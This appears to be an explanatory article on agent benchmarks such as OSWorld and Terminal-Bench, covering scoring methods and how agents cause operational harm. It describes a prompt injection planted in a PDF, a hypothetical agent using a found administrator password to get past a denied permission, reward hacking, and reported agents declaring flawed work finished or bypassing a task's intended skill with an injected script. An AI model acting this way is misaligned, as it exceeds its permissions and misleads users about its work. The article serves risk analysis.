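# Computer-use and terminal benchmarks for AI agents, and what they say about operational risk

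## What an agent benchmark is and what operational risk means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The model receives an observation, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until it stops or runs out of time. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines such a system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. The notice adds that people can deploy one with little or no human oversight.

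An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare agents. Each task comes with a computer and a way of checking the state of that computer afterwards. Computer-use benchmarks such as OSWorld give the agent a graphical desktop. Terminal benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench give it a command line, where it types commands and reads text. A high score on either is evidence that an agent can operate a computer. How strongly it also indicates danger depends on what goes into the score and what else has to happen before anyone is harmed.

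### The parts of a test

A test has six parts: an instruction, a machine, an agent, a harness, a budget and a verifier.

The instruction is a request in ordinary language, much like one a user would write. The machine is usually a virtual machine (a whole computer simulated in software) or a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), so that researchers can restore the same starting state before every run. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a configuration file for each task to put the right documents in place before the agent starts.

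The agent is the model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, prompts and memory and passes its actions to the machine. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), says the harness also enforces rules on what the agent may execute. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. It distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which starts the runs, records them and collects the grades. "Harness" on its own normally means the agent harness.

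The budget limits the steps, text, time or computing a run may use. Budgets vary widely. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests desktop agents at 150, 300 and 500 steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allows five hours per terminal task run, while *MetaPI* (2026), which also runs terminal tasks, cuts off any single command after 120 seconds. A failure can therefore mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it would have done it with a larger budget.

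The verifier, which is usually code, checks after the run whether the agent did the task. It mostly inspects the state of the machine, not the agent's account of its work. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the terminal set-up that *MetaPI* describes, the tests are added to the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them in advance. Some results are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context. For these, *OSWorld 2.0* uses a second model as a judge, which answers a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an open-ended grade.

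Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. A false positive is a run scored as a success even though the agent did not do the task. *OSWorld 2.0* points out that if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the code checks only the waypoints, an agent can earn credit with a driving route. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent satisfies the check without doing what the task asked. A false negative is a correct run scored as a failure. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one particular place. As a partial guard against these errors, designers often write a reference solution, a worked answer that must pass the verifier. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that every Terminal-Bench task includes one, along with the instruction, the container and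 the tests. A reference solution proves that the task can be passed, but not that the verifier accepts every right answer or rejects every wrong one.

### One small task through two interfaces

Suppose the instruction reads: rename the file `scan0041.pdf` in the Downloads folder to `rent-march.pdf` and move it to the folder Accounts.

On a desktop, the agent starts with a screenshot. The model has to find the Downloads icon in the image and return an action, such as a double click at specific coordinates. The harness performs the click, waits for the screen to settle (three seconds in *OSWorld 2.0*) and sends back a new screenshot. The agent then selects the file, presses the rename key, types the new name, presses Enter, cuts the file, opens Accounts and pastes. A careful agent checks one more screenshot before it stops. The task takes about eight actions, and each depends on reading the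 screen correctly, since a click one row too low could rename the wrong file.

On the command line, the agent works through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In *MetaPI*'s terminal set-up, the agent has only one tool, which takes a command and returns whatever text the command printed, including errors. The agent might first run `ls ~/Downloads` to list the folder, then `mv ~/Downloads/scan0041.pdf ~/Accounts/rent-march.pdf` to move and rename the file. If the Accounts folder does not exist, the command returns an error and the agent can create the folder. If the command works, it prints nothing, so a careful agent lists the Accounts folder to check that the file is there.

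Text suits a language model better than pixels do, which Bin and colleagues consider one of the terminal's main advantages. But the shell has fewer safeguards against mistakes. If a file called `rent-march.pdf` is moved into Accounts when a file with that name is already there, a desktop file manager will normally ask before replacing the old file, whereas `mv` by default replaces it silently.

A desktop agent can open a terminal window and type the same command as a terminal agent, so the boundary between the two kinds of agent is loose. Bin and colleagues draw it by asking, among other things, whether taking the terminal away would materially change the work. Verification need not depend on this distinction, because the same checks can be run on the disk after either agent finishes.

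### Binary completion and partial score

Say the verifier for the filing task makes three checks. A file with the original contents sits at the new location under the new name (worth 0.5); nothing remains at the old location (0.25); every other file is as it was (0.25). Five runs might end like this:

| What the agent did | New file in place (0.5) | Old file gone (0.25) | Other files unchanged (0.25) | Task score | Complete? |
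|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | yes | 0.25 | no |
| Deleted the file | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | no |
| Copied it and left the original | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | no |
| Moved it over an existing file | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | no |
| Moved it correctly | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | yes |

Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, and the partial score is the average of the task scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines both as percentages, with each task scored from 0 to 1 and counted as complete only if it scores 1. If the five rows were five tasks in a benchmark, binary completion would be 20% and the partial score 65%.

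The argument for partial credit is that a long task can fail at many points, and an all-or-nothing score treats an agent that made no progress the same as one that failed at the last step. *OSWorld 2.0* uses graded checkpoints for this reason, while keeping binary completion as its primary measure. In the table, however, an agent that does nothing earns a quarter of the marks, while one that deletes the user's document earns half, the same as one that leaves behind a harmless extra copy. An employer might well prefer the idle agent to the one that deleted the file. Careful designers try to give credit only for meaningful progress, but a partial score still measures how many checks passed.

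The third check also takes effort to write, because the designer has to think of what the agent might damage. Without it, the run that overwrote an existing file would count as a full success. Harmful changes made during a legitimate task are called side effects.

Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring broken runs. *MetaPI* records an evaluation error rather than a failure when the tests themselves time out, while *RSIAgent* gives a task zero if its set-up failed. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce different percentage scores.

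### One success in k tries, or k successes

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that files the document correctly once may fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Researchers therefore repeat runs. Suppose that the runs are independent and that each succeeds with probability p.

The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

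pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k runs succeed is:

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask for many candidate programs and use tests to find one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request properly every time. The two measures are equal at k = 1 but diverge quickly as k grows. In an example from Anthropic, an agent has a 75% chance of success on each run. The chance that all three of three runs succeed (pass^3) is about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%. At ten runs, pass^10 is under 6% and pass@10 is nearly 100%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repetition and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

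In practice p is unknown, so researchers run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 36% for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

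Pass^3, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of three runs of a task, has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because agents with the same single-run score can have different pass^3 scores. For example, suppose two agents both score 50% on single runs. If one always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^3 is 50%. If the other succeeds half the time on every task, its pass^3 is 12.5%.

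The estimates also require the attempts to be independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they hold only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A benchmark ensures this by resetting the machine between attempts. An office computer isn't reset, so an agent that deletes a file it needs on its first attempt can't try the task again.

The measure that matters for risk depends on who is running the agent. Pass@k matters for an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, since one success is enough, while someone who hands over the household accounts needs every run to succeed, which pass^k measures. Accidents also become more likely with repetition. If each run has a 1% chance of doing damage, the chance of damage at least once in a hundred independent runs is about 63%.

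### Four routes to harm

Operational risk is the chance and size of harm from an agent's actions on real computers. The harm can happen in four ways: a person misuses the agent, an outsider hijacks it, the agent does damage by accident, or it does something nobody authorised.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early browser-using agent, sorts the dangers by whether the user, the model or the website is at odds with the legitimate purpose. When it is the user, the danger is misuse. For example, someone who has broken into a company's network could tell an agent to send everything in the Accounts folder to an outside server. The request differs from the one in the innocent filing task, but the agent needs much the same skills to list, copy and move the files.

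An agent can be hijacked even if its user means no harm and the attacker has never touched the machine. The scanned PDF might contain a line telling the agent to email the folder's contents to some address. If the agent obeys, it has been hijacked by a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone plants in content the agent reads in order to divert it from its user's task.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the agent makes a mistake, as with the overwritten file. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in a sent email to a large sum transferred to the wrong party. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST's request, argues that unreliable behaviour is itself a security threat, because an agent that acts differently on each run can cause harm without pursuing a bad objective.

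Unauthorised action is harder to define. Suppose the machine denies the agent permission to write to Accounts, and the agent searches the disk, finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to finish the job. Neither the user nor an attacker asked for this, but it wasn't a slip, because the action achieved its purpose. NIST lists this kind of threat among the risks from uncompromised models, and mentions specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal against its intent) and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. It is not always clear whether an action was unauthorised or accidental. To find out whether the agent had any indication that the password was off limits, an investigator will need the trajectory, which is the full record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did.

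### Four conditions for harm

An agent can cause harm only if four conditions hold. It must be able to carry out the harmful actions. Something must trigger them: a malicious request, a planted instruction (a prompt injection), an ordinary request that the agent handles badly, or a tendency of the model itself. The agent must have access to the relevant files, accounts, passwords or networks. Finally, the safeguards on the agent and the defences of its target must be too weak to prevent the harm. OpenAI's safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful tasks, asking the user to confirm before the agent makes a purchase or sends an email, and monitoring for prompt injections. A target's defences include file permissions, backups and up-to-date software.

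The way a developer releases a model matters most for its safeguards. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Whoever runs a copy can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot restore them or take the copy back.

A more able agent is more useful to an attacker, which raises the risk of misuse. The effect of ability on accidents is less clear, because a more able agent may make fewer mistakes per task, but its owner may then trust it with more tasks and more passwords. In its request, NIST asks respondents how the risks vary with model capability, tools and deployment, which suggests that the agency considered the question open in January 2026.

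A capability benchmark measures only ability, and only for one combination of model, harness and budget. Its designers fix three other conditions in advance: the instruction is harmless, the agent has the access it needs, and normally no defender tries to stop it. Some *OSWorld* tasks require administrator rights, for example, so the testers give the agent the password. The score mostly leaves out how the agent treated any limits it faced. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks on a *τ-bench* run after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the shop's policy. *OSWorld 2.0* checks some tasks for side effects but reports them separately. Bin and colleagues find that Terminal-Bench provides little basis for observing whether an agent respected permissions.

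## Desktop benchmarks: OSWorld and its successors

OSWorld is a widely used desktop benchmark, and in a little over two years agents have gone from failing most of its tasks to passing most of them. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the first version in April 2024 with 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks are small jobs in a browser, a spreadsheet, an image editor and similar programs. In one, the agent has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and each task is scored as pass or fail.

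In the original study, humans completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. According to *OSWorld*, most of the failures happened because the agents could not reliably locate the right thing on the screen or did not know how the programs worked.

A benchmark that sends agents to live websites becomes outdated as those sites change. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 faults reported by companies and researchers over fifteen months, even though the lab had spent more than 400 hours on checks before the first release. Some sites had started blocking automated visitors, and a speed-test site had removed the data export that one task depended on. Other faults had been there from the start. In a task to double-space two paragraphs, for example, an agent could reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the checker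 should have accepted both.

About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs. They mostly rewrote the checkers and left the tasks alone, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. The lab also began running other people's agents itself, because research groups had been testing on their own copies of the benchmark and some had altered tasks in ways that raised their scores.

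In July 2025, the best system on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, was CoACT-1, which combines several models in one workflow and scored 60.76%. The best general-purpose model on its own, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 43.9%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, had reached 83.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by a company that makes its own agent, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast and how cheaply agents work, notes that several developers now report scores above the human baseline.

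The human score of 72% may be too low, though. XLANG Lab carried it over from the original study to the repaired benchmark. If the old checkers rejected correct work by agents, they may well have rejected correct work by people too, and a new group of people might score higher today. Agents have clearly passed 72%, but it is less certain that they are better than people at these tasks.

### OSWorld 2.0: longer work on a desktop that changes

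A score of 83.5% suggests that an agent could do a good part of an office job. *OSWorld 2.0*, which the same lab released in June 2026, tests this with 108 longer tasks. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the first version.

The human times are estimates. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the designers combined the midpoints. About 90% of the tasks came from the lab's own trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own work. The designers also tried interviews and questionnaires, but these produced few usable tasks. The workflows therefore resemble professional work but are mostly reconstructions by people who had studied the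 job.

The designers built 31 websites of their own to avoid the decay that had damaged the first version. MailHub stands in for Gmail, VaultBank for an online bank and TeamChat for Slack. Each site keeps its contents in a structured record, which the designers can reset before a run and the verifier can read afterwards. The agent can still search the open web.

The desktop also changes during ten of the tasks, as new emails or chat messages arrive and alter what the agent should do. In one, a manager posts the budget rules and approved suppliers for a set of purchase orders. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the supplier. An agent that read the channel only once would fill in the form wrongly even if it made no other mistake.

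Six tasks leave out information that the agent can get only by asking the user. A second model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. In a visa application, for example, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should notice the shortfall and request a new certificate before submitting anything.

The verifier applies an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. Judging models account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. The designers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge after comparing candidates with human graders on 20 tasks, where it agreed with the humans on 98.5% of checkpoints. They also had two people work through every task to confirm that it could be solved, but this is weaker evidence than a measured human pass rate. A competent professional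 might miss one check in 27, so people would not necessarily score 100%.

### The expense claim

One example shows what makes these tasks longer. The user has attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The receipts are in the inbox, the charges are in the bank account, and the employer's reimbursement rules are open on the screen. The user refers the agent to an earlier expense report for personal details.

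In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, the agent starts with the rules, which list an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for instance). At step 10 it moves to the inbox, which holds flight bookings, a conference receipt and two Airbnb receipts. The agent has to pick out the total of $2,353.99 from one Airbnb receipt that also lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38.

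At step 139 the agent opens the earlier report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank records by travel and finds four charges to match against the receipts. At step 274 it leaves the graphical programs to run a short Python script that assembles three attachments from screenshots of the evidence. Finally it fills in the claim with five lines of expenses, chooses an approver and submits at step 492 of the 500 allowed.

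The run earned 0.76. The agent made small errors in the location used for the daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments. Under binary scoring this is a failure, and an accounts department would probably agree, since it would have to send the claim back. But the claim has a report number and looks finished, so a user who trusted the agent would learn of the errors only when someone else found them.

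### Results at 500 steps

The designers ran the following tests themselves, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. "Batched" means the harness let the agent make several tool calls in one step.

| Model | Tool calls | Binary completion | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
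| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |

Three other models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks. The top two rows differ by only two or three of the 108 tasks, which is too few to show that one model is better. The gap between the two benchmarks is much larger, with Opus 4.8 passing more than four in five of the old tasks and about one in five of the new ones.

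OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Opus 4.7 on partial score while writing about a quarter as much text, but it finishes fewer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes from such comparisons that extra computing mostly adds partial progress, which all the stronger agents can achieve with little computing, and that going on to finish a task takes much more.

Completion falls with the length of the task:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
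|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a results page from the project's data partner, reports that a larger step budget did not enable the top agents to succeed on the longest tasks. The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks, and an agent with a 16% chance of completing each one would score zero about one time in twenty. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the strongest model tested. It supports the claim that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, but it doesn't establish a length beyond which agents cannot succeed.

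Task length explains only part of the difficulty. Even on tasks of under 45 minutes, the best agent in the table completes only 24%. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, the designers found that only 11.1% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7), while 44.4% were hard (below 0.3). Some of these tasks require quick reactions or watching a video, which people do easily. The designers therefore doubt that the link between how long a task takes people and how often agents succeed, seen in software work, fully applies to desktop tasks.

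### How 54.8% and 20.6% fit together

The binary score shows that the agent can't have done about half the job on every task, even though its partial score was 54.8%.

Suppose each task has 27 checks of equal weight, and that the agent passes each check with the same probability p, independently of the others. It then completes a task with probability p^27. For a completion rate of 20.6%, p would have to be

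p = 0.206^(1/27) ≈ 0.943

so the agent would have to pass about 94% of checks, and its partial score would be about 94% too. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. Running the sum the other way, an agent that passes each check with probability 0.548 would complete a task about once in eleven million attempts (0.548^27 ≈ 0.00000009). Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of 108.

The passes must therefore cluster by task. On about a fifth of the tasks the agent passes everything. Its average on the rest follows from the two published scores:

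(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) × 100 ≈ 43%

The clustering has two likely explanations, which can't be distinguished from the averages alone. Tasks may differ in difficulty, so that an agent gets nearly everything right on some and very little on others. Or the checks within a task may depend on one another, for example if one misread rule makes six fields of a form wrong.

Stanford's AIMS Lab offers some evidence for the first. On its *OSWorld 2.0* page, the lab fits a model that gives each agent one number for ability and each task one for difficulty, then tests it on results held back from the fitting. Given a random pass and a random failure, the model assigns the pass a higher chance of success about 94% of the time. The test is generous because the 1,835 results come from only eight agents on 108 tasks. The same agent often attempted the same task under several settings, so the model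 was usually fitted to a near-copy of the result it had to predict. Still, the finding is consistent with some tasks being within reach of today's agents and others not.

The partial score can therefore rise a long way without the model completing more tasks. If Opus 4.8 raised its average on the unfinished tasks from 43% to 60%, its partial score would go from 54.8% to about 68%, and it would still complete 20.6% of tasks.

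The type of harm determines which of the two scores is more relevant. Binary completion is the better measure for a fraud that needs a complete and consistent set of documents, because one wrong document makes it fail. Partial credit is more relevant when a thief wants any confidential file, since an agent that gets halfway and copies one folder may be enough.

### How the agents fail

On the first OSWorld, agents often failed because they didn't click on the right thing. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the leading agents can mostly operate the programs and write the code for its new tasks, but that they lose track of what they were asked to do. They drop a requirement from the instruction, overlook a message that arrives midway, or guess when they should ask.

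In the purchase-order task, Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that came in late. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. In the visa task, weaker agents submitted the application without the financial evidence, while Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it.

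Some failures occur because the screen changes after the agent takes a screenshot. In a hotel-booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the page. It correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Other failures come from a lack of specialist knowledge. An agent asked to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing worked for 202 steps and produced a part that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. It scored 0.35.

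Agents seldom check their work, which is the most important finding for anyone who delegates to them. They spent less than 7% of their activity detecting and repairing their own errors. The designers also labelled the problems in each run, and found that GPT-5.5 stopped too early or declared the work done without adequate checks in 83% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 in 80%. Opus 4.7 ran short of steps or time in 24% of its runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%, so a bigger budget would not have helped GPT-5.5 much unless it had also continued working past the point where it considered the task finished.

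These labels are rough. GPT-5.5 assigned them from summaries of the runs, including its own, and people then verified them. Each model went through the benchmark only once. In about 40% of each model's runs, the labels also record a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the automatic scoring, so some of the "failures" may come from problems with the benchmark. Even so, the pattern matches the expense claim, in which the agent submitted a flawed report and stopped.

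This matters more for accidents than for misuse. When an agent reports that it is stuck, its user loses some time, but when it presents a wrong claim as finished work, the error passes to whoever relies on it next.

### What a desktop score measures

A desktop benchmark gives the agent a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, but GPT-5.5's score mostly doesn't reflect how well it uses them. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the model devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and APIs, which let programs exchange data without a screen. A separate count in the paper classes this as the model's main approach in 71% of runs. It made meaningful use of menus and clicks in only 27% of runs.

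Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between programming and using the screen, at roughly 37% each, and used the screen as a person would in 81% of runs. Yet the two models earned almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 49.1%, so similar scores can evidently reflect quite different skills.

One browser game was meant to test whether an agent can react to a moving picture. GPT-5.5 passed by inserting a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The designers classed the intended skill as "untested" in that run, but the pass still counted. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 57.8% to 36.1% on the six tasks with moving screens, and at least part of that lead comes from this script.

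So the score measures whether an agent can bring an Ubuntu machine into a required state by any available route. That arguably makes it a better measure of dangerous ability than a pure test of clicking, because an intruder would not care which route the agent took. But it makes the score a poor guide to performance on computers with fewer routes, such as a locked-down office machine that gives the agent only a picture of the screen. It also means that an agent that does well on desktop benchmarks will often do well on terminal ones.

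The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. These shortcuts also skip the warnings that a desktop program shows before it does damage.

### OSWorld-Pro: scoring the steps

Checking only the final state of a run doesn't show where it went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, also scores intermediate progress. It divides each of 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the agent must complete each one before going on to the next. The tasks use more programs than those in the first OSWorld and run on 19 varieties of Linux, some of them obscure.

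Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling sample runs step by step. The researchers then chose a model to do the same job, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads the whole run, including screenshots. In 94.1% of cases, it agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

A task counts as passed only if the agent completes every subgoal that the annotators considered possible, and the headline score is the share of tasks passed. NVIDIA ran all the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, and Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 75.7%. Wang and colleagues contrast the 75.7% with 83.4% on OSWorld, although elsewhere they describe the 83.4% only as the score of "the top Opus model". GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the judge, scored 74.8%, so its judging did not obviously favour its own runs. The best open-weight model reached 55.1%.

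The top six models score within 3.3 points of each other, and the judge is too imprecise to rank them. If errors were independent, a judge that grades 94.1% of subgoals correctly would misjudge at least one in roughly 42% of nine-subgoal tasks. The errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be lower, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

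The agents' results are clustered too. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. If it had passed or failed each one independently, it would have finished about a quarter of nine-subgoal tasks, but it finished three quarters. The design explains much of the clustering here. An agent that fails an early subgoal can't attempt the later ones, so one mistake causes several failures in the same task and none in the others.

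Scoring the route also reveals behaviour that a final check misses. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Models also differed in how long they pursued impossible subgoals, such as selecting a menu option that did not exist. Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 after 39.8. Persisting for longer wastes money and may also be a warning sign, since *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents turned to forceful workarounds when blocked.

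Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro and at best 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, all graded pass/fail. Part of the drop on *OSWorld 2.0* must come from task length, because Opus 4.8 needed about 67 steps per task on OSWorld-Pro and about 190 on *OSWorld 2.0* with single tool calls. The strictness of the checks probably matters too. A judge that relies on screenshots may accept a completed form with a wrong account number, an error that code reading the stored record would detect.

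Other offshoots test narrower things. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), for example, covers professional scientific software and asks practising scientists which tasks are important and difficult.

### Scores since June 2026

Newer models have done considerably better on *OSWorld 2.0*, but the models' developers ran most of the tests. The entries below come from *osworld 2*, a table kept by the software vendor Steel, and from an earlier edition of that table, also titled *OSWorld 2.0*.

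| System | Score | Who ran it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% partial, 41.7% binary | Anthropic | August release; Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% partial, 28.25% binary | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | about $16 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% partial | OpenAI | August release; offline tasks only, with simulated delays |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% partial | OpenAI | OpenAI published no binary score at launch |
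| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% partial, 20.6% binary | the benchmark's designers | June release, all 108 tasks |

The best reported binary score doubled over the summer, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test conditions changed. *OSWorld 2.0* comes in dated releases because repairs to tasks and websites can shift the scores, and it describes results as comparable only within one release. Anthropic's run used a later release than the June tests and also changed the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's run for Astra covered only part of the benchmark. The changed conditions probably don't explain all of such a large gain, but the scores don't show how much of it came from better models.

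The kind of score also matters when comparing Fable 5.1 and Sai, which are five points apart on partial score but more than thirteen apart on binary completion. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists only partial scores, so it includes Fable 5.1's 77.9% but not its 41.7% completion rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead charts binary completion from the official leaderboard. Binary completion is better for judging how often an agent finishes a job, but as of 3 September, when Yutori last updated its page, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June.

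## Terminal benchmarks: Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench is the standard test of agents on the command line. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports computing research, released it in May 2025 and had revised it five times by November 2026. Over that period the best published score rose from 43% to 84%, dropped to 34% and then rose to 71%. The drop happened because the tasks became harder, so a score is of little use without knowing which version it came from.

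### What a task contains

Terminal-Bench's launch post shows that each task is a folder containing an instruction, a recipe for building the container, a reference solution and the tests.

The Terminal-Bench team calls its score the resolution rate, which is a form of binary completion. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the score is generally an average over several runs of the whole set. The team's current instructions call for five tries at each task. The averaged result is a single-run success rate, not pass^5.

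The harness can be a commercial product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Some of these products don't work with every company's models, so the team also wrote Terminus, a deliberately simple harness that gives any model one tool, a terminal window to type into. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, a model using the successor, Terminus 2, reads the window's current contents and replies with an analysis, a plan, the next commands and a statement of whether the task is complete.

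### One task from instruction to verdict

In one of the original 80 tasks, the agent analyzes a Raman spectrum of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A Raman spectrum measures how a material scatters laser light. Under the task's instruction, which Epoch AI reprints, the agent receives the measurement's output file and has to fit curves to two peaks, known as G and 2D. It must then write the position, width, height and offset of each peak to `results.json`.

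Physicists normally plot such a spectrum in wavenumbers (waves per centimetre) and expect graphene's G peak near 1,580 and its 2D peak near 2,700. This file lists wavelengths in nanometres, so the agent has to notice the unit and convert the column before fitting the data.

In the run that the launch post describes, Terminus looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions without converting the data. The fitting routine still returned an answer, because it fits the closest curve it can to whatever stretch of data it receives. The results included impossible values, such as negative heights and enormous widths. The agent said it was checking whether the numbers made sense, but it missed these errors.

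The team presents this run as an example of how agents fail. A test that only checked whether `results.json` existed in the right format would have passed the run, so a sound verifier has to compare the numbers with values the task's author knows to be right.

In another of the team's examples, Terminus with GPT-4.1 was asked to build the core of the Linux operating system from source code. It installed a text editor, got stuck in its interactive screen and gave up. This failure is more obvious than the Raman run's because a user would see at once that there was no working system. The Raman run left a tidy file, much like the flawed expense claim on OSWorld 2.0, and a colleague could have put its numbers in a paper.

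### How the versions differ

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | first release | 43.2% (Claude 4 Opus, May 2025); 52% (Warp, June 2025) |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks, more checking | under 65% in the conference paper |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | repairs to 28 tasks | 83.8% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026); 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
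| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | new and harder tasks | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol, at release); 42.7% (Claude Opus 5, later) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired, longer time limit | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |

Anthropic reported a score of 43.2% for Claude 4 Opus, which was then a record for the benchmark but also the lowest score on the model's results sheet (Terminal-Bench, 2025). A month later, the software company Warp reached 52% with its own agent, according to Terminal-Bench's *News* page.

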